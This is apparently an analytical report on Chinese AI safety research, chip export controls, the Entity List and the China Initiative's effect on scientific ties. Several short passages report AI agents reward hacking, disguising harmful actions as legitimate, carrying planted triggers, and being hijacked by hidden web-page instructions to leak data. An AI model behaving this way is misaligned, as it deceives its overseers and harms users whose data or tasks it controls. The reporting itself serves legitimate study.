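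Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety tests of any kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have done other tests privately. The 857 may also include many versions of the same model, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family alone has more than 100, and a developer could reasonably test only a few versions.

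The companies' safety teams appear to be small. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. The two run a safety community in China whose students often work at these companies, so they have some inside knowledge, but they were also seeking donations to fill the gap they describe. The companies have recently been doing more safety work. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi model for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's measures to stop its AI agents from cheating on tasks.

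### Output since 2023

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts only papers and preprints that have substantial Chinese authorship and are about large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It treats a group as leading if at least one member was among the last two or three authors on three or more of those papers, since people in those positions usually guide the research.

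The later figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

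The number of groups fell from 13 to 11 because the rule for inclusion became stricter, and the comparison with 2026 is sound only if Concordia AI kept the same rules after that. The two latest paper counts each cover a single month, which may have been unusually busy or quiet. Even under the same rules, the number of groups would rise as the field grew, because researchers who coauthor more papers reach the threshold of three more easily.

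The growth is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. In 2026 Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. If that share held in April, it contributed to about six papers that month, as many as Concordia AI found for all of China in an average month of mid-2023.

Chinese safety research has therefore grown while the chip controls were in force. This doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because Concordia AI's count begins in April 2023, six months after the first general rule, and has no earlier period for comparison. The monthly average more than doubled just after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, but the tighter rules are an implausible cause. Papers published that winter would mostly have been started before the new rules, and ChatGPT had already made large models a popular research topic.

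Chinese AI safety research may have grown more slowly than the field as a whole. The count of Chinese safety papers grew by about 80 per cent a year from early 2024 to April 2026, while the number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. However, the two counts use different definitions, and the conference papers include Chinese ones. The difference in growth is so small, and the data so rough, that it can't be attributed to chips.

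The selection rule also limits what the count can show about computing power. If a shortage pushed a group from large models to small ones, its new papers would not be counted even if they were still about safety. But Concordia AI treated Llama 2 as a large model, and its smallest version has 7 billion parameters and runs on a single good chip, so many of the papers could have come from groups that the controls hardly affected.

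Limited money and jobs also hold back the field, and a change in American chip policy would not remove these obstacles. Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money", and EconoTimes found no figures on how much they receive. Foreign charities can't easily make up the shortfall, because Chinese law requires them to either register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account.

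Safety research by two of the groups in the 2024 report is also hard to assign to one country. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but researchers based in the United States did the work that put it on the list. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company. Chip controls would affect these two groups quite differently from a group at a Beijing university.

### Strong and weak topics

In 2024 the most common subject was alignment, or getting models to act as people intend. Several groups studied "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Others examined whether training a model to follow certain values in one language carries over to another. Robustness was also a common subject, and much of that work looked for new attacks. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat, for example, planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shopped online. Tsinghua researchers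 and the company RealAI used altered images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

Chinese groups also wrote safety tests for models. A test from Tianjin University checked models for signs of power-seeking and self-awareness. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES tested for ordinary harmlessness as well as Chinese values such as harmony, so a high score on it would not mean quite the same thing as a high score on a Western safety test.

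*The State of AI Safety in China* found relatively little Chinese work on interpreting the most advanced models, although interpretability was by then the largest area of safety research at the leading international conferences. The report attributes this partly to its own selection rule, which left out much interpretability research because it uses smaller models. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation, because export controls barely slow interpretability research on small models.

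By 2026 AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had become a major subject of Chinese AI safety research. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a wave of Chinese papers on how agents fail. Some agents put finishing the task ahead of safety, and some disguised harmful actions as legitimate ones. State agencies were also worried. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make the agent program OpenClaw leak data.

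Chinese companies and the state have given less attention to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Official language has since become stronger. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, but did not call for slower development.

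### The argument that chip controls make AI less safe

Several people at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, that companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. This argument works only if a shortage reduces testing, less testing makes models less safe, and companies would use at least some of any extra chips for safety.

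Graylin and colleagues do not name these people or give data on how much testing any company cut. Chinese companies also want the chips for commercial reasons, so they would have an incentive to make the argument even if it were false. Still, the people making it know how their own companies divide computing power, which outsiders mostly don't.

### Do companies short of chips cut testing?

Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Suppose a company gives DeepSeek-V3 100,000 long tests of 100,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all. With about 37 billion parameters in use and two operations per parameter per token, the tests take

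2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹⁰) = 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training the model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 4,500 times as many as the tests. Chips work less efficiently when a model writes long answers than when it reads. Even if that made the tests use 20 times as much computing power, a company that skipped them would save the equivalent of less than half of one per cent of the computing power used for training.

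The argument is much more plausible for experiments that train large models. Comparing five methods of safety training on a company's best model may take thousands of chips for each method, which the company could otherwise use for its products.

A shortage of staff probably limits testing more than a shortage of chips. Companies often train AI agents on practice tasks with automatic scoring, and an agent may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the practice tasks Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their code's change history. Finding such leaks requires skilled people more than chips. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders wanted senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies widely saw delay as too costly.

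The controls could indirectly reduce the staff time spent on safety. Graylin and colleagues report that adapting models to Chinese-made chips takes a lot of engineering work, and a company might reassign safety staff to do it. But they also describe the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The most advanced Chinese training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies reached through partners abroad. If the United States closes that route, as its November 2026 rule on rented computing power aims to do, the pressure on safety teams could increase.

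Chinese companies must test consumer AI products before release, a stronger requirement than any in the United States, according to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. A shortage would therefore mostly threaten voluntary tests, including many for dangerous abilities.

### Does less testing make models less safe?

A test makes a model safer only if somebody responds to the result by retraining the model, restricting its use or delaying its release. Outside groups also test Chinese open-weight models. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a modest priority tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Outside tests can partly replace a developer's own, but they usually come after release. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded,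 so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates leading models, comes closest to measuring whether safety is improving. In May 2026 it reported better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform less than a month earlier, so some of the rise may come from changes in measurement. The rise also doesn't show that companies had tested less, because a more capable model can do more harm even with equally good safeguards.

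### Where would extra chips go?

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies generally treat safety as an obligation to regulators and seldom as a research priority. Much of what the regulators require is political. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study that found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A company could meet all of these requirements without examining whether its model would help someone make a weapon. Even with more chips, it would have little reason to do more safety testing than the law required.

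A Chinese lab with more chips would have strong reasons to use them for new models and paying customers. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and pursuing a goal like that could use almost any number of chips.

American companies have not always put computing power into safety either, although they face no export controls at home. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share. This one case is weak evidence about China, but it shows that a company with a large supply of chips will not necessarily devote a large share of them to safety.

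These incentives could change. China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September 2026, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that it is becoming harder for the industry to treat safety as secondary. DigiChina's expert forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* left open whether Xi's speech at the conference would lead to more technical safety research or just tighter regulation. If the rules came to require tests for dangerous abilities, companies would have to run them on whatever chips they had.

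The H200 deliveries of 2026 could help show whether extra chips lead to more testing, because they went to large internet companies and many smaller developers probably got none. If extra chips do have that effect, the large companies should start publishing more safety results than the smaller ones, or results from more demanding tests. SemiAnalysis stopped counting in mid-September, a few weeks after the first large deliveries, which was too early to see a difference. ByteDance's new safety department appeared that autumn, but it could just as easily be a response to regulators.

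### Slower progress may also reduce risk

Even if the controls reduce testing, they may make AI safer overall by slowing the development of dangerous abilities. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, treats the growing capability of Chinese models as the main threat and their open release as part of it. On this view, a weaker model can be safer than a stronger one even if it is tested less.

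A chip shortage could reduce both the harm a Chinese model can cause and the share of that harm that testing prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model could cause 100 units of harm and testing prevents 60 per cent of it, which leaves 40. If the shortage lowers the possible harm to 80 units, the controls help only if testing still prevents more than 50 per cent of it. At 55 per cent, 36 units remain, and at 40 per cent, 48 remain. Nobody has measured either effect for Chinese models, but most tests need little computing power, which suggests that the loss of testing is fairly small.

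The export controls could slow Chinese developers less as China's own chips improve. Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international chips in 2026, according to people Graylin met, and he cites congressional projections that China will make chips equal to the H200 in 2028. Whether Chinese developers have enough safety staff by then will depend largely on whom they hire and train in the meantime.

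## The Entity List and research at Chinese universities and firms

US chip controls apply to products, while the Entity List applies to named organisations, including some of the universities that train China's AI researchers. Seven Chinese universities with defence links published fewer papers with American partners after 2019, around the time the United States listed most of them. Some studies of Chinese firms find that export restrictions reduce innovation, and others find that they increase it. None of this research examines AI safety separately. Most joint safety work remains legal, and American caution probably prevents more of it than the law does.

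### What a listing forbids

Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. For many organisations, everything subject to US export rules needs a licence, and the most common policy is to presume refusal. The exceptions that let exporters ship some goods without a licence generally don't apply. The table combines guidance from BIS with advice that the engineering society IEEE (2019) gave its members.

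| Activity with a listed university | Does the listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Co-writing a paper based entirely on open research | No |
| Reviewing or publishing its researchers' papers | No |
| Hiring one of its former employees | No |
| Hiring someone who still works there | The university's licence rules apply to that person |
| Sending it a graphics card | Usually yes |
| Showing its staff controlled, unpublished technology | Often yes, even inside the United States |

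American universities often avoid more than the Entity List restricts, because a mistaken export can lead to fines or prosecution. Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024) tells staff to contact the export compliance office before they work with a listed institution or host a visitor from one. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* includes a risk evaluation as well as the legal questions. BIS also refers universities to the China Defence Universities Tracker, an Australian database that covers many institutions the United States has not listed.

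Even light paperwork can discourage researchers. In April 2019 BIS put Renmin and Tongji universities on its Unverified List, which is milder than the Entity List and covers organisations whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. Americans could still work with the two universities after obtaining a signed statement, but ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* predicted that this requirement would deter some universities.

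A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". He is careful about contact with Chinese colleagues even though his research is public. He also now finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Neither is one of the seven defence universities, so the caution seems to extend well beyond them. Violations seem rare. Universities reported at least nine possibly illegal exports to listed organisations in ten years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). The low number could mean that the caution works, there was little to prevent, or universities missed some cases.

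A proposed funding rule could soon matter more than the Entity List because it is broader. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed barring federal funding for scientific collaboration with China. As of August, the rule was due to take effect in December, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that drew on the Washington Post. Under the rule, a federally funded laboratory could lose federal money for joint work that the Entity List allows.

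### The Seven Sons study

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are seven civilian universities with close ties to China's defence industry, including Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Lu and Xiao collected 361,573 of these universities' publications, in all fields, from the Web of Science. They removed single-author papers, assigned each remaining paper to its first author's country, and counted the universities' papers with partners in the United States, China and other countries each year.

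The number of papers with American partners increased from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, whether a Chinese or an American author led them. The number with other Chinese institutions and with partners in countries such as France and Russia kept increasing until 2023. Lu and Xiao conclude that the sanctions pushed the universities towards these other partners. They argue that the pandemic is unlikely to explain the decline, because it would have reduced collaboration with other countries too.

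That argument has some force, but the study has no comparison group of unlisted Chinese universities. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, The Wire China reported. The Seven Sons may simply have followed the national trend. US officials were also refusing visas to more of their students and staff, which could have reduced joint papers even if the universities had not been listed.

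The dates of the listings also don't match the decline well. Lu and Xiao write that the two Harbin universities joined the list in May 2019, but BIS probably added them in 2020. Work on most joint papers published that year would already have begun, so a 2020 listing could hardly have started the decline. Beihang had been on the list since 2001, according to ChinaFile, yet the Seven Sons' work with Americans grew for more than a decade after 2007. A listing evidently doesn't have to end collaboration, though it may do more damage when relations are already bad and universities fear being investigated.

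Some of the study's numbers look wrong. It reports that the seven universities led 249,151 jointly written papers, 203,112 of them with American partners. That share, more than four-fifths, is implausible. The direction of the trend may still be right, but the totals are unreliable. Lu and Xiao call their findings preliminary and say they have not yet estimated a causal effect or examined the papers' quality.

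It is also uncertain whether sanctions caused the shift to other partners, because papers with Chinese and third-country partners were already increasing before 2019 and would probably have kept increasing without them. To show that new partners replaced American ones, a study would have to follow individual researchers and check whether those who lost American co-authors found new ones faster than their colleagues did. It could also compare the universities listed in 2020 with similar unlisted ones.

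### Fewer patents at listed firms

The firm studies have better comparison groups. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, uses patent records for about 28,000 Chinese firms, 182 of them on the Entity List. Its main difference-in-differences comparison matches firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting histories.

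Listed firms applied for 9.9 per cent fewer patents than if they had followed the comparison group. The fall was 14.0 per cent when Cao and colleagues weighted patents by quality, measured by citations in the first three years relative to similar patents. This second figure may overstate the loss of quality, because a firm that loses American partners may also lose American readers who would have cited its work.

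The whole decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listed firms without such partners patented no less than before, and possibly more. Across all listed firms, collaboration with American inventors fell and collaboration with inventors in richer Asian economies, such as Japan and Singapore, rose. The Asian increase came from other listed firms, because those that had lost American partners worked less with Asian inventors and more with Europeans.

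The loss of co-inventors is a plausible cause of the decline, but firms with American partners probably differed from the rest in other ways too. They may have relied more on American components or sold more abroad, either of which would have made a listing more harmful. Cao and colleagues also found that when the US government listed Chinese firms in a technology field, US firms in that field with earlier Chinese collaborators applied for fewer patents.

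### More spending at listed firms

Chinese companies may spend more on research after being added to the Entity List. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied manufacturers traded on Chinese stock exchanges and found that being added to the list raised research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) by 16.58 per cent the following year. The increase was larger at state-owned firms, and government subsidies were one of the causes. However, the higher research intensity had little effect on innovation output, or a negative one.

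Falling assets could explain at most part of the 16.58 per cent rise that Hu and colleagues found in the ratio of research spending to total assets. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) examined spending and assets separately for 2015 to 2022, matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones. They found no significant change in research spending, but assets fell by about 6 per cent and government subsidies rose by about 23 per cent. If spending is constant, a 6 per cent fall in assets raises the ratio by only 6.4 per cent (1 ÷ 0.94 − 1).

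The rest may be due to which firms the United States lists. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed, and such firms might have increased their research anyway. Hu and colleagues found that both research spending and intensity were higher, but Hayakawa and Yang say that study did not adjust for this selection. The asset result is also uncertain, because it became statistically insignificant when Hayakawa and Yang used a second method.

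Listings may shrink firms by much more than 6 per cent. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), which uses data on private and publicly traded companies from 2012 to 2024, estimates that a listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. It found no significant effect on a measure of solvency. A firm that lost 36 per cent of its assets and kept its research budget unchanged would show a 56 per cent rise in research intensity.

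### The 2007 China rule

An older restriction appears to have increased innovation. In June 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain civilian products that US exporters knew, or should have known, were going to military users in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them from the final version. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones.

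Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by almost 90 per cent relative to the earlier average. Total imports of these products fell by 55 per cent, so other countries had not fully replaced American suppliers. The affected firms increased research spending by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

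The dropped products make a better comparison group than imports in general, because BIS had considered controlling them too. But BIS didn't drop them at random. It looked first at military usefulness, then at how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same products. Firms that bought the more militarily useful products might have received more government support for research even without the rule, although most of the response came from firms that the state did not own, which suggests otherwise. The percentages also start from a low base, so the share of firms applying for any patent rose by only 2.8 percentage points.

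| Study | Restriction | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Not the focus | Down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Entity List | Up 16.58% relative to firm size | Little or negative effect |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | No significant change | Not the focus |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | Up 49.1% | Up 41.3% |

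The findings may conflict largely because the restrictions differ. The 2007 rule cut off particular products, which gave firms a reason to invent substitutes, but it did not publicly name the firms, and their engineers could keep working with Americans. The Entity List names organisations, which makes potential partners wary of them. The study of the 2007 rule also follows firms until 2013, so they had longer to develop alternatives. However, some other studies that Albertson and colleagues cite also found more patenting after Entity List designations, so this explanation is not conclusive.

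### How spending can rise while results worsen

A firm that loses access to American goods has to spend money just to replace them. For example, a company might have a research budget of 100 million yuan, all of it for new products. After the company is listed, subsidies help raise the budget to 117 million, but replacing American design software and retesting products with other suppliers' parts costs 30 million. That leaves 87 million for new products, 13 per cent less than before. If the company's patents rise and fall in proportion to that spending, they also fall by 13 per cent, even though its total research budget has grown by 17 per cent.

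Subsidies can pay for equipment and salaries, but they cannot easily replace a co-inventor who knew which approaches had already failed. Research also takes time to produce patents, so a study that ends a year or two after a listing will capture the spending but miss some of the resulting patents. Patents could therefore fall at first and rise later, as the 2007 study would suggest, but only if firms can eventually replace what they lost.

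### Journals and conferences

American rules can also affect where researchers at listed organizations publish, because many leading publishers and conferences are legally based in the United States. In May 2019, after BIS listed Huawei, the IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, the IEEE reasoned that parts of the review process were not open to the public and so might fall under the export rules.

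Chinese scientists objected, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, eleven days after its first statement. The US government had clarified that the controls did not apply to the society's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*.

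The revised IEEE statement allowed employees of listed organisations to submit papers, edit, review and speak at open conferences. IEEE told members to consult their own lawyers about private discussions, and warned that technical emails to these employees might fall under the export rules. Members therefore still faced legal risk in the informal conversations where many collaborations start.

The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026 was based on a similar mistake, because it confused the Entity List with the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The Treasury freezes the assets of people and organisations on the SDN list and bars Americans from almost all dealings with them, as the *Program and Events FAQ* (2025) explains. The Entity List only restricts exports. NeurIPS counts peer review and publication as services, which US organisations may not provide to an SDN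 but may provide to an organisation that is only on the Entity List.

The NeurIPS handbook of 23 March was the first to tie submissions explicitly to US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) lists Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology among the Chinese organisations under some form of US sanction. NeurIPS corrected the rule after four days.

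The Chinese response lasted longer. The science association CAST stopped funding travel to NeurIPS and redirected the money, partly to Chinese conferences. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also bars researchers from listing NeurIPS papers as representative achievements when they apply for CAST's own project funding, a narrower restriction than some reports suggested. CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies evaluate them fairly. Even so, a former NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

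Some researchers wanted the NeurIPS Foundation to leave US jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Moving the conference alone would not be enough, because US law would still bind the foundation that runs it. This is the case for the 2026 meeting, which is in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. Governments can also loosen the rules, as the US Treasury did in 2004 when it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran.

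### Listed organisations and AI safety research

Several listed organisations publish work that counts as AI safety research under a broad definition. Beihang researchers study attacks that make image-recognition systems and language models misbehave. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei co-wrote a widely cited 2023 survey of why language models produce false answers. Whether that survey counts as safety research depends on the definition used in a given dataset. No one appears to have published a count of safety papers from listed organisations.

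For these groups, a listing may restrict small experiments that the general chip controls allow. A university whose entry covers all items subject to US rules needs a licence even for the slower American chips that other Chinese universities can usually buy freely. It could still rent computing power in China or use Chinese chips, so the listing may cause more inconvenience than lost research.

The loss of American co-authors could matter more. If safety research resembles the patenting that Cao and colleagues studied, the groups with the closest American ties would suffer most, and their American partners would lose something too. But patents are a weak guide to safety papers, because companies file patents to protect products. A safety researcher at Beihang can still read American papers, download open-weight models and publish without an American partner.

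Extra research money after a listing may not help safety either. A company that has just lost its American suppliers has an urgent reason to spend the money on replacing them, and safety research does little to help with that. University safety researchers would more likely keep publishing but work more with Chinese and European colleagues. National paper counts would then barely change, even though fewer Americans would know the people doing the work.

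## The China Initiative and scientific ties between the US and China

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Researchers have measured its effect on scientific ties much more carefully than that of the chip controls, though it was neither an export control nor a visa rule. After 2018, Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors received about 6 per cent fewer citations a year than expected. Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States published less, and more doctoral students chose other English-speaking countries. Losing co-authors and researchers probably threatens AI safety research more than losing readers does, because most safety papers are free online.

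### The cases and the wider campaign

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018. Prosecutors brought 77 cases, according to a press tally cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small share of the initiative's cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many others, prosecutors accused researchers of failing to disclose Chinese posts or income while they received US federal funding. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022 after protests from scientists, Asian Americans and people inside the government, Technology Times reported.

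The China Initiative frightened many researchers who were never charged. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading US universities, 16 per cent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the programme.

Other measures began at about the same time as the China Initiative. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, started investigating scientists' foreign ties three months before the initiative began, and the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" for all the 2018 restrictions on joint research. Flynn and colleagues start their analysis in 2016, when hostility to China rose during the presidential campaign. Neither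 study can separate the effect of the prosecutions from the effects of the other measures and the political hostility.

### Chinese scientists who lost American co-authors

Aghion and colleagues used Scopus, a large database of scientific papers, to follow researchers in China from 2013 to 2021. They compared 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012, and had no European ones, with 17,858 who had relied as heavily on Europeans and had no American ones. Their difference-in-differences analysis gave more weight to researchers in the second group who resembled those in the first, and allowed trends to differ by field, seniority and past record. They measured changes from 2015 in case researchers had reacted early to Donald Trump's election in 2016.

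| Yearly outcome per researcher | Average before | Estimated change | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3.06 | −0.07 | −2% |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% of journals | 0.18 | −0.016 | −9% |
| Citations to that year's papers | 63.6 | −3.9 | −6% |
| Co-authors' average h-index | 14.9 | −0.4 | −3% |

After the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers with American partners found new co-authors as often as a comparison group with European partners did, but their co-authors had weaker records than before. They kept working with long-standing American partners and found fewer new ones. Aghion and colleagues suggest that Europe may have gained the most from this shift. Their study cannot test that, because the comparison group was chosen for its European partners.

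The total fall in top-journal papers was about four times the fall in the American share of them, counting an American who is one of four authors as a quarter of a paper. That is roughly what would happen if every lost co-author had been essential to the paper.

Citations fell by 13 per cent among the third of researchers who had been cited most before the programme, and by about 6 per cent in each of the other two thirds. Losses were also greater in fields that Americans dominated, such as materials science and chemical engineering. Researchers who had mostly worked with an American last author published 23 per cent fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American partners had played supporting roles saw almost no decline. This last comparison leaves out computer science, where author order is a less reliable sign of who did what.

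### Is the European-linked group a fair comparison?

The two groups' citations were already diverging significantly before 2018 (p = 0.006), so the parallel-trends assumption behind the 6 per cent estimate is doubtful. There was no such earlier divergence in top-journal papers. When Aghion and colleagues divided citations by the average for all papers published that year, the divergence was no longer significant and the fall was 5 per cent. In a looser sample of anyone with at least one American or one European co-author, the fall was 4 per cent. The true effect is probably around 4 to 6 per cent.

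The groups also differed by field, with a quarter of the American-linked researchers in health sciences, compared with 14 per cent of the European-linked ones. The study period includes two pandemic years. Weighting can correct for the mix of fields, but not for any difference in how the pandemic affected work with American and European laboratories.

As a further check, the study repeated the analysis on an earlier sample as if the programme had begun in 2010. It found a statistically insignificant 3 per cent fall in citations. But the margin of error runs from a 9 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise, so the test could easily have missed a false effect as large as the reported one.

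A fall in citations does not necessarily mean that the papers got worse. American papers cited the affected researchers 12 per cent less, possibly because the researchers had less contact with American readers. Citations from China and from the rest of the world outside Europe fell by about 5 per cent, which is better evidence of a decline in quality. Citations from Europe did not fall. New European co-authors may have brought new European readers, but a general decline in quality should have reduced citations there too.

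A similar 2024 study by Moxin Li and Yang Wang found a considerably smaller loss. Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to its method, which matched researchers on their output just before 2018. Suppose a scientist in the comparison group normally publishes every other year but happens to publish every year from 2015 to 2018. Matching would pair her with an affected scientist who always publishes yearly. Her output would return to normal after 2018, and declines like hers would hide a loss in the affected group. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two studies comes from matching.

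Aghion and colleagues found that the researchers they studied lost 355 top-journal papers a year, about 1 per cent of China's total. They also estimate that China as a whole lost about 20 per cent of its top-journal papers, but this figure is much less certain than their main result. They multiplied the fall in the American share of those papers between 2017 and 2021, five percentage points, by four. This assumes that the restrictions caused the whole fall, and that scientists with few American ties lost as much per missing co-author as those with the most. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high.

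### Where students went

Flynn and colleagues used CVs posted on ORCID, a website for academic profiles, to study researchers' movement. They identified 129,223 people who started doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2008 and 2019, and 50,890 graduates of US universities who took jobs. They inferred Chinese ethnicity from names and compared ethnically Chinese people with everyone else before and after 2016. The figures below come from the paper's 2025 revision.

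| Outcome | Average for everyone | Change for ethnically Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in the United States | 23.9% | −3.5 points |
| Doctorate in another English-speaking country | 16.9% | +2.2 points |
| First job in the United States after a US degree | 85.3% | −3.6 points |
| First job in another English-speaking country after a US degree | 2.6% | +0.85 points |

The 3.5 percentage point fall in enrolment is 15 per cent of the average enrolment rate, and the fall in graduates staying is 4 per cent of the average stay rate. Enrolment fell most among students from the top tenth of universities, by 5.7 percentage points.

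Other English-speaking countries, such as Canada and Australia, gained nearly two-thirds as many doctoral students as the United States lost, but only about a quarter as many job-seeking graduates. Enrolment in China did not rise, so better Chinese universities are unlikely to explain the fall in US enrolment.

This is good evidence of displacement, but the data could not have shown a loss of researchers. The doctoral sample includes only people who started a doctorate somewhere, so it would leave out a student who gave up on research after 2016. People who post their CVs on ORCID also publish more than other researchers, so the results may not hold for less active ones.

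Flynn and colleagues estimate that tensions between the US and China kept 5,760 Chinese students from attending US doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. They assume about 6,900 Chinese students would otherwise have started each year. A 15 per cent fall in each of the four years would come to about 4,100 students, so they seem to have used a larger percentage.

Formal rules explain only part of the fall in Chinese enrolment. It began in 2016, before the China Initiative and the shorter visas, and was larger at universities in Republican-leaning states. Earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students that could explain the fall. Ethnically Chinese students from countries other than China were also less likely to choose the United States. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students were avoiding a country they saw as hostile, which fits this evidence better than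 a change in any single rule.

### Who cites whom

After 2016, papers from China cited American research less often relative to British research. An earlier version of the study, based on 2.1 million Chinese papers, put the fall at 1.4 percentage points of all references, or 6.5 per cent of the usual American share. American teams cited Chinese papers about as often as before, relative to British teams, although ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States cited research from China less.

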